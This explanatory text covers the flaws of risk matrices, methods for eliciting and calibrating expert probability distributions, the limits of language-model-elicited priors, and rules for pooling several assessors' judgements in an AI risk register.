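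A careful team can correct unclear definitions and unequal steps, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that other faults come from the grid itself. A two-by-two matrix, the smallest possible, is enough to demonstrate them. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a boundary at 0.5, and let risk be their product. The matrix rates a hazard "low" if it is low on both scales, "high" if it is high on both, and "medium" otherwise.

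| Frequency | Severity | Risk (product) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Low |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | High |

The two hazards rated "low" differ by a factor of 16, but the matrix cannot separate them because they share a cell. Cox calls this poor resolution. This small matrix is guaranteed to order two hazards correctly only when one is rated "high" and the other "low". If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, that is one pair in eight. For typical matrices, Cox says the share can be below 10%.

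The table also reverses a ranking, since the "medium" hazard has a risk of 0.09 and one of the "low" hazards has 0.16. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains why this happens. Points of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a rise in severity offsets a fall in frequency. Cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must cut across cells. Some points in a higher-rated cell therefore lie below the curve and have a lower risk than points in a lower-rated cell that lie above it.

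A risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, a "medium" rating and a risk of 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.3 has frequency 0.45, a "low" rating and a risk of 0.135. Every "medium" hazard on this line has a risk below 0.125, and every "low" one has a risk above it. A manager who puts "medium" hazards ahead of "low" ones would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. If severity and frequency rose together, the hazards would lie along the diagonal from "low" to "high", and the matrix would order the two groups correctly.

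Likelihood and impact could be negatively or positively correlated in an AI register. Organisations work hardest to prevent the gravest failures, which makes those failures rare and produces a negative correlation. But Murphy and Matthews note that an AI system's complexity can make failures both more likely and more damaging. They split complexity into two observable factors so that assessors do not count it twice. Assessors use the model's complexity to score likelihood and the system's autonomy to score impact.

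Cox also set minimum conditions for trusting a matrix. The weakest, in Eight to Late's account, is that every risk in the top category must be greater than every risk in the bottom one. A top-category cell therefore can't share an edge with a bottom-category cell, so a matrix needs at least three categories. The Standard Intelligence threshold creates only two, and they meet along an edge between the cells scoring 8 and 12. Some accepted risks just below that edge will be greater than some treated risks just above it.

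### How often the defects appear in practice

The problem Cox warned about is mathematically possible but may not be common in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested his warning on twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and Cox considered negative correlation dangerous. They placed each infection in a matrix based on criteria from the UK's National Health Service and compared its rating with its frequency times its severity.

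The ratings had poor resolution, since risks rated "low" ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. But they did not reverse the order of any real infections. Epstein–Barr virus, rated "medium", had a risk of 90, well above everything rated "low". Reversals appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated "medium" although their risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were lower than that of a real virus rated "low". The test is only partly reassuring, because it covers twelve hazards, none of them high risks, and the researchers chose the severity values by their own judgement, in tenfold steps.

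JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review of petroleum industry risk matrices by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who found 527 papers in an industry database and narrowed them to 30 that recommend and demonstrate a matrix. Most of the papers they examined coloured the cells inconsistently, with some "red" cells less risky than some "yellow" ones. Five of the 30 number their levels downwards, so that 1 is the worst, and this can change the ranking. With upward numbering, the medicine entry (3 × 4 = 12) outranks an "unlikely" catastrophe (2 × 5 = 10). With downward numbering, the medicine entry scores 3 × 2 = 6 and the catastrophe 4 × 1 = 4, so the catastrophe ranks first because lower scores are now more serious.

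The reviewers also found that moving the boundaries between categories slightly could reorder the risks. They found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions. Their sample consists of papers that promote matrices, so it shows how advocates use them but doesn't measure how much money or safety companies have lost as a result.

Krisper collects 24 defects in risk matrices and groups them by the stage of assessment at which they arise. One example compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's four-level scales the car scores 6 and the plane 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car 26. (Krisper mistakenly gives about 100 litres for the car, and the correct figure makes the reversal worse.) Krisper concludes that organisations should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods,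 but concedes that some defects would remain. An analyst with exact figures can still overlook an important factor, and may still wait years to learn whether an estimate was good.

### What a distributional score repairs

Letting assessors spread probability over the levels fixes the problems caused by making them choose one. It does little to fix problems with the levels themselves, and defining the levels in terms of probabilities fixes only some of those.

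| Defect | Probability spread over levels | Levels also pinned to probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The register hides how unsure the assessor is | Repaired | Repaired |
| A tiny change of opinion moves the score by a whole level | Repaired | Repaired |
| The choice of level numbers alters the ranking | Remains in any mean score | Repaired for likelihood, remains for impact |
| Different risks within one level look the same | Remains | Remains, but the width of the level is visible |
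| Frequent, mild risks outrank rare, grave ones, or the reverse | Remains | Remains until impact has a measured scale too |
| Assessors have different events in mind | Remains | Remains |

Assessors' biases can also affect distributional scores. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk matrix input data biases*, analysed risk matrices from industry and found that assessors cluster their likelihood ratings towards the middle of the scale and rate consequences too high. An assessor who tends to choose "possible" when she must pick one level may well put too much probability on it when she can spread probability across all five.

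### The case for keeping matrices

The risk consultant Talbot (2018), one of the more careful defenders of matrices, agrees with much of the criticism but values them for keeping a workshop on track, making priorities more consistent and prompting discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also credits them with presenting data concisely, although members of the public got only 7 of 18 comparisons right in a study by the Winton Centre. His main objection is that critics examine badly defined matrices without the information that goes into them. He notes that Cox's paper contains a poor table of consequences and no proper descriptions of likelihood.

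Better descriptions would prevent many of the disagreements in this section, but not ties or reversed rankings, which occurred in the small matrix above even though every frequency and severity was exact. Krisper warns that discussing risks can feel like an achievement whether or not it leads to better choices. A team could have the same discussion while filling in a distribution.

Wilkinson and David (2009) offer a more modest defence of the matrix in *Back to Basics*. They argue that matrices can compare risks with one another, for example within a single system, but cannot establish whether any one risk is tolerable. Vatanpour and colleagues would likewise use the matrix only as one input to a decision. On either view, a medicine company could use its matrix to choose which entries to examine first, but could not use a score of 8 as its reason for leaving the model alone, which is how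 the Standard Intelligence threshold works.

### Reference scenarios

Once the team has defined the event and the levels, it can use the calibration workshops in the Standard Intelligence manual to check whether assessors apply them in the same way. If one assessor scores nearly every reference scenario one level higher than her colleagues do, she probably reads the scale differently. If she differs only on the scenario about drug interactions, she may know something they don't, and pressing her to agree would lose that knowledge.

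Wisakanto and colleagues give familiar events as reference examples for each likelihood level, such as a natural pregnancy with triplets, and assessors judge how much more or less likely the AI failure is. Several of the examples are at the wrong level. The table puts a straight flush in poker between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and four of a kind between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The true odds are about 1 in 72,000 and 1 in 4,165 respectively, so their levels should be swapped. Three double sixes in a row, a 1 in 46,656 event, is listed two likelihood levels too high. A team that trained on these examples could all agree and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

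The severity table has a similar flaw. One level equates 700 deaths with $7 billion of damage, or $10 million per death, while the next equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death. Assessors who think in deaths would therefore place the same disaster at a different level from assessors who think in money, even if both groups knew the table well.

Nobody can look up the correct level for an AI failure that has never happened, the way they can check a poker hand. A team can partly make up for this by including examples of failures in earlier models whose frequency it has since measured, and revealing the measured figure only after everyone has scored. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that assessors may anchor on even good examples and give less thought to risks unlike them.

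## Eliciting a distribution from one assessor

The event in the medicine entry is now precisely defined as an injury to at least one user within a year, with the filter running. An assessor who has read the test reports will have a view on how likely this is, but she has probably never expressed it in probabilities. Elicitation means asking her questions that help her do so.

A distribution over likelihood levels describes the assessor's uncertainty about the underlying rate. To make the rate concrete, the team can ask her to imagine 1,000 companies that each run this service for a year, and to estimate the share in which a user would be harmed. She does not know that share, so she spreads her probability over its possible values.

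### Four formats for one belief

Suppose she finds a share of about 5% most plausible, can easily imagine 10%, and would be surprised by 20%. The table shows how she might express this belief in four common formats if she were perfectly consistent. It uses the level ranges from the previous section, where "unlikely" means 0.3% to 3% and "possible" means 3% to 30%.

| Format | Questions | Her answers | Weak point |
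|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How would you divide 100 chips among the five levels? | 13 on "unlikely", 86 on "possible", 1 on "likely" | The choice of levels influences the answer |
| Median and quartiles | Which value is the truth equally likely to lie above or below? Which values split each half again? | 8%, then 5% and 12% | The extremes remain unknown |
| Three points | What are the lowest and highest plausible values, and your best guess? | 2%, 15% and 5% | The probability outside the bounds is unclear |
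| Four questions | The same three, then: how confident are you that the truth lies between the bounds? | 2%, 15%, 5% and 80% | The shape of the distribution remains open |

The Standard Intelligence procedure uses the chip format, whose output can go straight into the register. Some evidence suggests that this format makes people less overconfident. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) showed participants the whole range of possible answers, divided into intervals, and asked for the probability of each. In three experiments, this significantly reduced overprecision, which is too much certainty that one's estimate is accurate. Haran, whose dissertation develops the method, reports that it sometimes eliminated the bias.

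The drawback is that people who divide probability among categories tend to drift towards giving each category an equal share, which psychologists call partition dependence. Suppose the assessor believes the top two of five levels have a combined probability of 0.6%, but her answers drift a tenth of the way towards an even spread. An even spread would give those two levels 40%, so she reports about 4.5%. If the team had merged them into one level, the even share would be 25% and she would report about 3%. Errors of this size matter at the top of the scale, where a few percentage points can dominate the mean. The drift may also explain part of the improvement that Haran and colleagues measured, since it widens every distribution, including those that were already wide enough. A team can test for it by repeating the question with the levels divided differently.

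To give a median and quartiles, the assessor first names the value that she thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. She then supposes the truth lies below that value and divides the lower range into two equally likely parts, and does the same for the upper range. The answers fix the middle half of the distribution but not the tails. Someone with an upper quartile of 12% might put either 1% or 10% of her probability above 30%. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2025) adds that direct questions about probabilities and medians demand statistical expertise that many experts lack.

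The three-point format is easier to answer, but people pay little attention to how much probability their bounds should contain. In an experiment described in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Some had to give ranges they were 90% sure of, others 75% or 50%, but all three groups gave equally wide ranges.

The four-question format lets the assessor choose her own bounds and then say how confident she is in them. In two of the three studies in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), overconfidence was 0.61 standard deviations lower overall with four questions than with three points. The uncertainty range is 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible or large.

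Many users of the format ask for the bounds before the best guess, hoping the assessor will think about extreme cases before she settles on a number. The order seems to matter little. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, randomly varied it in three experiments with 550 adults, who answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. The order had no significant effect on the accuracy of best guesses in eight of nine tests, and it changed neither the width of the intervals nor how often they contained the correct answer.

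### From four answers to a beta or PERT distribution

Assessors who choose their own confidence levels give intervals that a team cannot compare directly. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, rescale them to a common level. With lowest value *L*, best guess *B*, highest value *H*, stated confidence *C* and target confidence *S*,

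new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper bound = B + (H − B) × S/C.

To turn the assessor's 80% interval into a 90% one, the team multiplies the distance from her best estimate of 5% to each bound by 90/80. The bounds move from 2% and 15% to about 1.6% and 16.3%. If she had been only 50% confident in the original interval, the multiplier would be 1.8 and the lower bound would fall to −0.4%, which is impossible, so the team would set it to zero.

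Hemming and colleagues warn that the four answers do not define a probability distribution. The assessor has not said whether her best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, or how the remaining 20% probability is split between values below and above her interval. Anyone who draws a curve from her answers has to assume both.

A common choice for an unknown probability is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at *x* is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1), and

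mean = α/(α + β), mode = (α − 1)/(α + β − 2).

If the team takes her 5% to be the mode, it can set α = 1 + 0.05*k* and β = 1 + 0.95*k*, where a larger *k* gives a narrower curve, and adjust *k* until about 80% of the probability lies between 2% and 15%. With *k* = 20, the parameters are α = 2 and β = 20, and the interval holds 78%. A slightly larger *k* would match her answer exactly, but whole-number parameters keep the arithmetic simple.

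The PERT distribution is a beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with mode *m*. Its formulas are

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a), β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a).

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use ordinary beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the damage from a cyberattack. If the team enters the assessor's bounds as the minimum and maximum of a PERT distribution, the distribution gives no probability to values outside them, although she gave those values a 20% chance. Murray and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the minimum and maximum until the curve fits the expert's stated confidence. For the medicine entry, limits of 0% and 30% achieve this.

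| | Beta (2, 20) | PERT with limits 2% and 15% | PERT with limits 0% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 9.1% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Probability between 2% and 15% | 78% | 100% | 80% |
| Probability above 15% | 16% | 0% | 12% |

Choosing between the beta and the well-fitted PERT curve makes little difference here. Mistaking plausible bounds for absolute limits matters more, because it lowers the mean by about a third compared with the beta curve and removes the upper tail.

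The meaning of "best guess" matters just as much. The beta curve has a mode of 5%, a median of 7.9% and a mean of 9.1%. If the assessor meant 5% as her median, the team's curve puts the risk too high. The team could have prevented this by asking her which of the three she meant.

Falconer and colleagues describe a way to avoid asking for probabilities at all, which is to infer them from decisions that experts have already made. In their example, a neural network learned from 3,152 images of colon tissue, each labelled with the majority diagnosis of seven pathologists. The network processes an image many times with different parts randomly switched off, and so produces a spread of probabilities for a precancerous growth. An analyst then fits a beta distribution to the mean μ and variance *v* of these values:

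α = μ × [μ(1 − μ)/v − 1], β = (1 − μ) × [μ(1 − μ)/v − 1].

A mean of 9.1% and a standard deviation of 6% give almost exactly the curve above. The method reproduces any biases the experts had, and it needs a long record of similar decisions, which a company facing a new kind of failure doesn't have.

### SHELF and IDEA

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator interviews the assessor. He needs to understand probability but not the subject being assessed. The two first agree on the exact quantity to estimate and the evidence she will use, and he keeps a written record throughout. He then asks for her plausible bounds, then for her median and quartiles. Instead of asking for the median and quartiles, he can have her distribute chips across ranges of values to show how likely she thinks each range is. He fits a curve to her answers while she watches.

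The facilitator then tells the assessor what the curve implies beyond the answers she gave, which is the most useful part of the interview. The beta curve above implies a 13% chance that the true share is below 3% and about a 1 in 180 chance that it is above 30%. If she finds the second figure far too low because the filter has never faced real users, she changes her answers and the facilitator fits a new curve. When several experts take part, they first answer privately, then discuss their differences and agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion might hold.

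IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The protocol combines steps from older procedures, according to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018). Each expert studies the question, privately answers the four questions, and then sees her answers on a graph beside the other experts' anonymous answers. A facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of different readings of the question, without pressing for agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results mathematically. Hemming and colleagues ran the process by teleconference and email in five weeks, so it suits a company that cannot bring its experts together.

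### How often intervals hold the truth

Neither protocol guarantees that the assessor's probabilities will be good. The best-documented bias is that people set intervals that are too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants had to set limits that would contain the true value 90% of the time. The table compares their results with three studies that used the four-question format and rescaled the intervals to 80%.

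| Study | Participants | Target | Intervals that held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | Groups of 21, 24 and 34 experts in public health or ecology | 80% | 68% |
| Hemming and colleagues, first round | 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef | 80% | 69% |
| Mandel and colleagues | 550 adults in the US and Canada | 80% | 62–67% |
| *Fermian guesstimation* | Participants in an estimation experiment | 90% | 30–35% |

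The questions differed, so the format alone may not explain the gap between the last row and the others. But even the better results fall well short of the target. If the medicine assessor is typical of the experts in the first row, her interval from 2% to 15% warrants about 68% confidence. Widening it to 80% confidence gives 1.5% to 16.8%, a modest correction. If her intervals were as poor as those in the last row, she would need to make them nearly three times as wide.

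Mandel and colleagues also cite work by Budescu and Du, in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right, and 50% intervals were too wide. People seem to be worst at judging extremes, which matter most for catastrophic failures.

### Anchoring and recent incidents

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a figure and adjust too little. Falconer and colleagues note that the figure may come from the question itself, as when an analyst asks for the probability that a proportion is at most 0.8. In a risk register, the obvious anchor is last quarter's score. An assessor who sees "possible" in the cell may start from that rating and move only a few chips.

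The evidence on how strongly this affects experts is mixed. Hemming and colleagues found that participants mostly kept their first answers, changing a median of only three best guesses out of 13 after feedback and discussion. But in the experiments by Mandel and colleagues, people who gave a best guess first did not give narrower intervals, as they should have if they had anchored on it. In a test closer to the register's situation, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, working in a field he knew well, and an assessor with no firm view of a new failure has less reason to object to a wrong figure.

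Availability bias means judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* attributes it to ease of recall and memory of recent experience, and recommends that experts write down the reasons for their judgements. Suppose a newspaper reports that another company's chatbot has poisoned a user. The story is relevant evidence, but the same headline can result from one poisoning in 10,000 conversations or one in 100 million. An assessor who has to write "moved 20 chips to 'likely' because of the newspaper report" will at least notice that she needs the number of conversations, and a reviewer can check whether the other product had a filter.

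### Testing an assessor with seed questions

A seed question has an answer that the organisers know, or soon will, but the assessor does not. For the medicine service, one might be "In what share of 5,000 test conversations did version 1.8 recommend more than the maximum safe dose?" After a dozen or more such questions, the team can see how often the assessor's intervals contained the true answer, how wide they were compared with other people's, and whether she tended to guess too high or too low. If the true failure rates are often above her upper bounds, she is probably underestimating the failure rate being assessed too.

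Credentials are a poor substitute for this test. Hemming and colleagues asked about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density, and later compared the answers with measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Gender mattered more. Women's 80% intervals contained the true value about 81% of the time and men's about 61%, though the women's intervals were also wider.

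Writing the questions takes experts away from the elicitation itself. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a study of an oyster parasite in which the organisers prepared 15 questions with two international experts. The two could not take part in the elicitation workshop because they had seen the answers. A company with only two people who understand a failure could hardly do the same, since neither could then help assess it.

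Luck also has a large effect on the results of a short test. An assessor whose 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time has a 10% chance of getting eight or fewer right out of 13. An assessor whose 80% intervals contain it only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting at least ten right and looking well calibrated. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, which reuses the reef data, points out that rescaling intervals to a common confidence level adds more noise. A dozen questions can expose a very overconfident assessor but cannot rank two fairly good ones, which matters when weighting assessors by past performance.

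### What training and feedback change

After the reef participants saw and discussed one another's estimates, 44 of the 58 who remained changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. Of the 45 who changed their intervals, 25 improved their hit rate, typically by one more correct answer out of 13. The hit rate stayed the same for 12 and fell for eight. No control group revised its answers without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again.

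Much of the benefit came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the figure to 0.6. The measured value was 0.14. Two questions also proved ambiguous, even though the agencies that collected the data had reviewed the questions.

Instructions can make answers more coherent without making them better calibrated. In their last experiment, Mandel and colleagues reminded participants on the page that the lowest value must be below the best guess and the highest above it, and screened more strictly for inattention. The share of complete and coherent answers rose from about 75% to 89%, but the 80% intervals contained the true value 62% of the time, no more often than before.

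*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* lists other remedies that have been tried, including training, financial incentives, warnings about overconfidence and splitting the task into smaller pieces. People often remain overconfident even when they frequently learn that they were wrong, and *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* concludes that feedback may not fully correct the problem. Changing the task looks more promising. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* presents a computer tool that infers which range of values is consistent with a person's repeated choices. In four experiments, it greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that ask for estimates directly.

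### When the failure is new

Someone assessing a new AI failure usually has no base rate (how often the event occurred in past cases) to start from. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate against.

Few people are qualified to give such a distribution, because someone judging the medicine entry should understand both drug interactions and how language models and filters fail. A pharmacist may assume that a model that answers 99 questions correctly understands the subject, while an engineer may not know how small an overdose can be dangerous. Murray and colleagues needed experts with a similarly rare combination of skills to work part-time for up to a month to complete a single model of cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants suggested using skilled general forecasters instead, but left open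 whether such people can judge highly technical questions about AI.

When there is no base rate, assessors borrow one from a reference class, a set of cases they consider similar. They may reasonably disagree about which cases are similar. Suppose that one of four earlier versions of the company's model injured a user within a year, as did two of 60 comparable services run by others. The first class gives an estimate of 25% and the second about 3%. The earlier versions are more similar to the new one than the other services are, but there are only four of them, and none had the filter.

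The assessor can make this choice explicit by giving each class a weight. If she gives 30% to the first class and 70% to the second, her mean is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3.3%, or about 10%. A colleague who reverses the weights gets about 18.5%. They can now see that they disagree about which cases are relevant, and can argue about that instead of about chips. Choosing the weights is still a matter of judgement that no calculation can settle.

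### Language models as a source of priors

Researchers have begun asking language models for priors because suitable experts are scarce. Most of this work concerns regression, which predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, from features such as its size. Each feature has a coefficient that sets how strongly it affects the prediction. An analyst with little data needs a prior for every coefficient, and the language model supplies each prior's mean and standard deviation.

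Selby and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can produce usable priors of this kind without any examples. According to Jackson and colleagues, Selby's group also found that the models favoured well-documented subjects, disagreed with one another and were hard to check without true answers. AutoElicit (Capstick and colleagues, 2025) puts one question to a model in many wordings and mixes the answers into a single prior. Experts can add their knowledge in plain language. Jackson and colleagues caution that its designers validated it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, and that questions about AI risk may be much more ambiguous. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) examined how well suggested priors agree with data, for instance on cement strength.

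*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, November 2026) reports a more demanding test, comparing priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Google model with the best standard priors that use no outside knowledge. On New York housing data too recent for the models to have memorised, the language model's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8%. It helped marginally on two other datasets and increased the average error on a fourth. On 18 further problems, it helped on six and did harm on four. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with "feature_1" and so on, Claude returned the same uninformative prior every time, so the benefit came from what it already knew about the named subjects. Elicited priors may therefore help less with failures nobody has written about.

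Asking repeatedly did not help. The errors in different answers had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99, even between models from different companies, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of an average of *K* estimates, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between their errors:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

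If each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the average of 20 independent estimates has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the error only falls to 4.9 points. A team that treats the 20 answers as independent experts would think its result is more than four times as precise as it is.

The models also misjudge their own uncertainty. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better (43% for Claude Opus 4.5, under 10% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5), but more reasoning time didn't consistently help. On the American health survey questions, the models' median estimate was 18%, while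 the true median was about 40%. Zou and Liu found the uncertainty stated by more recent models unreliable too.

Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. On a set of questions with known answers, they measured how far the correct answer lay from each estimate, as a multiple of the width of the stated interval. Suppose 95% of the answers lay within 1.5 widths of the estimate. If the model then estimates 5% for the medicine entry, with bounds of 2% and 15%, the width is 13 points and the corrected interval is 5% plus or minus 19.5 points, or 0% to 24.5% after removing negative values. The correction is only reliable if the new question resembles the old ones, and questions about smoking rates and salaries are a poor guide to how far a model will err on a failure that has never occurred.

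A company that wants to use a language model as an assessor should therefore count it as one assessor, however many times it asks, and should not assume that the model's stated confidence is accurate. Simulated cyber experts have produced estimates close to those of one group of human experts, but Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the system making the estimate has the same kind of architecture as the system it assesses. If the model behind the medicine service recommends a harmful dose because its training data contained an error, another model trained on similar data may classify the dose as safe and score the risk as "rare".

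## Combining several assessors, with a panel of 272 experts as the case

A register holds one score per risk, so a team with several assessors has to combine their distributions into one. Suppose assessors A and B both assess the medicine entry. A trusts the filter and splits her probability evenly between "rare" (1) and "unlikely" (2). B expects users to phrase their questions in ways the filter misses, and splits his evenly between "likely" (4) and "almost certain" (5). The Standard Intelligence manual leaves the choice of rule to the team, and the common rules combine these two distributions in very different ways.

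### The weighted average

The simplest rule is a weighted average, which statisticians call a linear pool. With weights *w* that add up to 1,

pooled probability of level k = w₁p₁(k) + w₂p₂(k) + … + wₙpₙ(k).

Averaging A's and B's distributions with equal weights puts 25% on each of levels 1, 2, 4 and 5, and nothing on level 3. If the team treats the levels as equally spaced, the mean is 3. With an impact of 4, the entry scores 12 and just reaches the treatment threshold. Neither assessor thinks 12 is possible, since A's possible scores are 4 and 8, and B's are 16 and 20.

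The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shows where this uncertainty comes from:

variance of the pool = average of the assessors' own variances + variance of their means.

A and B each have a variance of 0.25. Their means, 1.5 and 4.5, are both 1.5 away from the pooled mean of 3, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the pool's variance. Disagreement therefore accounts for 90% of the total variance of 2.5. Two assessors who each put 25% on each of the same four levels would produce an identical pool without disagreeing. They would need more tests, whereas A and B should first compare what they know about the filter. The team can't distinguish these two situations from the pool alone, so it should keep the individual distributions in the register too.

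Averaging the ends of the assessors' intervals is a bad way to combine them. In an example from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either interval and lies outside both. Averaging the probabilities instead spreads belief over the whole range from 0 to 11.

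Averaging experts' best guesses also tends to give larger errors than averaging their distributions. In an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 questions from 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as averaging the distributions with equal weights and taking the median. A team should therefore collect distributions even if it wants only one number.

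### The normalised geometric mean

The second rule multiplies the assessors' probabilities instead of adding them:

pooled probability of level k = p₁(k)^w₁ × p₂(k)^w₂ × … × pₙ(k)^wₙ ÷ S.

S is the sum of these products over all the levels, and dividing by it makes the result add up to 100%. If any assessor gives a level zero probability, the product for that level is zero, however much probability the others give it. Every level gets a zero from A, B or both, so S is also zero, and the rule can't combine their distributions because it would mean dividing by zero.

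Forbidding zeros only partly solves the problem. If A and B each put 1% on every level they had ruled out and split the rest as before, the geometric rule puts the probability of "likely" or above at 48%, close to the 49.5% from averaging. If A then lowers her 1% figures to 0.1%, the geometric result falls to 23%, while the average falls only to 48.6%. Few people can tell a 1% belief from a 0.1% belief, yet under the geometric rule that difference roughly halves the pooled probability of a serious problem.

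If the assessors agree on how probable new evidence would be at each level, the geometric rule gives the same result whether the team updates everyone's distribution before pooling or pools first and updates once. Averaging lacks this advantage, but it gives the same exceedance probability whether the team merges levels before or after pooling, which the geometric rule generally does not. For a register meant to flag dangerous failures, averaging seems the safer default because one confident assessor cannot cancel another's warning.

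### Cooke's performance weights

Neither rule determines how much weight each assessor deserves. Roger Cooke's method, known as the Classical Model, derives the weights from answers to seed questions and then takes a weighted average. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, set out the formulas. For each seed question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These three values create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the shares observed over *n* questions, the mismatch between them is

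I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

and the expert's statistical accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − F(2n × I(s, p)),

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, produce a record at least this poor. A second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over a wide range. Then

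weight ∝ accuracy × informativeness, if accuracy is above a cutoff, and 0 otherwise.

The theory requires a cutoff but does not specify its value, so analysts usually choose the value that gives the combined distribution the best score.

An expert's weight depends mostly on accuracy. The table applies the formula to ten seed questions. It assumes that the correct answers that fall outside the expert's 90% intervals are split equally above and below them, and that the rest are split equally on either side of the expert's median.

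| True answers outside the 90% intervals, out of 10 | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

An expert with two misses gets about eight times the weight of an equally informative expert with four. An expert with six misses gets less than 1% as much, even if her distributions are three times as informative. Luck can produce such differences in so short a test. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the chi-squared approximation is poor for so few questions, and think it can detect only large differences between experts.

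Such differences are common, however. A standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis of good calibration for about three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies. Choosing the expert with the best point estimates does not help much. When Nane and Cooke picked the expert in each panel whose medians had the smallest percentage error, that expert's accuracy score was typically only 0.02.

### Tests against equal weights

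Weights that fit past answers may not fit new ones, so Cooke and colleagues tested them out of sample. They calculated the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the weighted pool on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits, each with two test questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 42 wins would be about 1 in 5 million.

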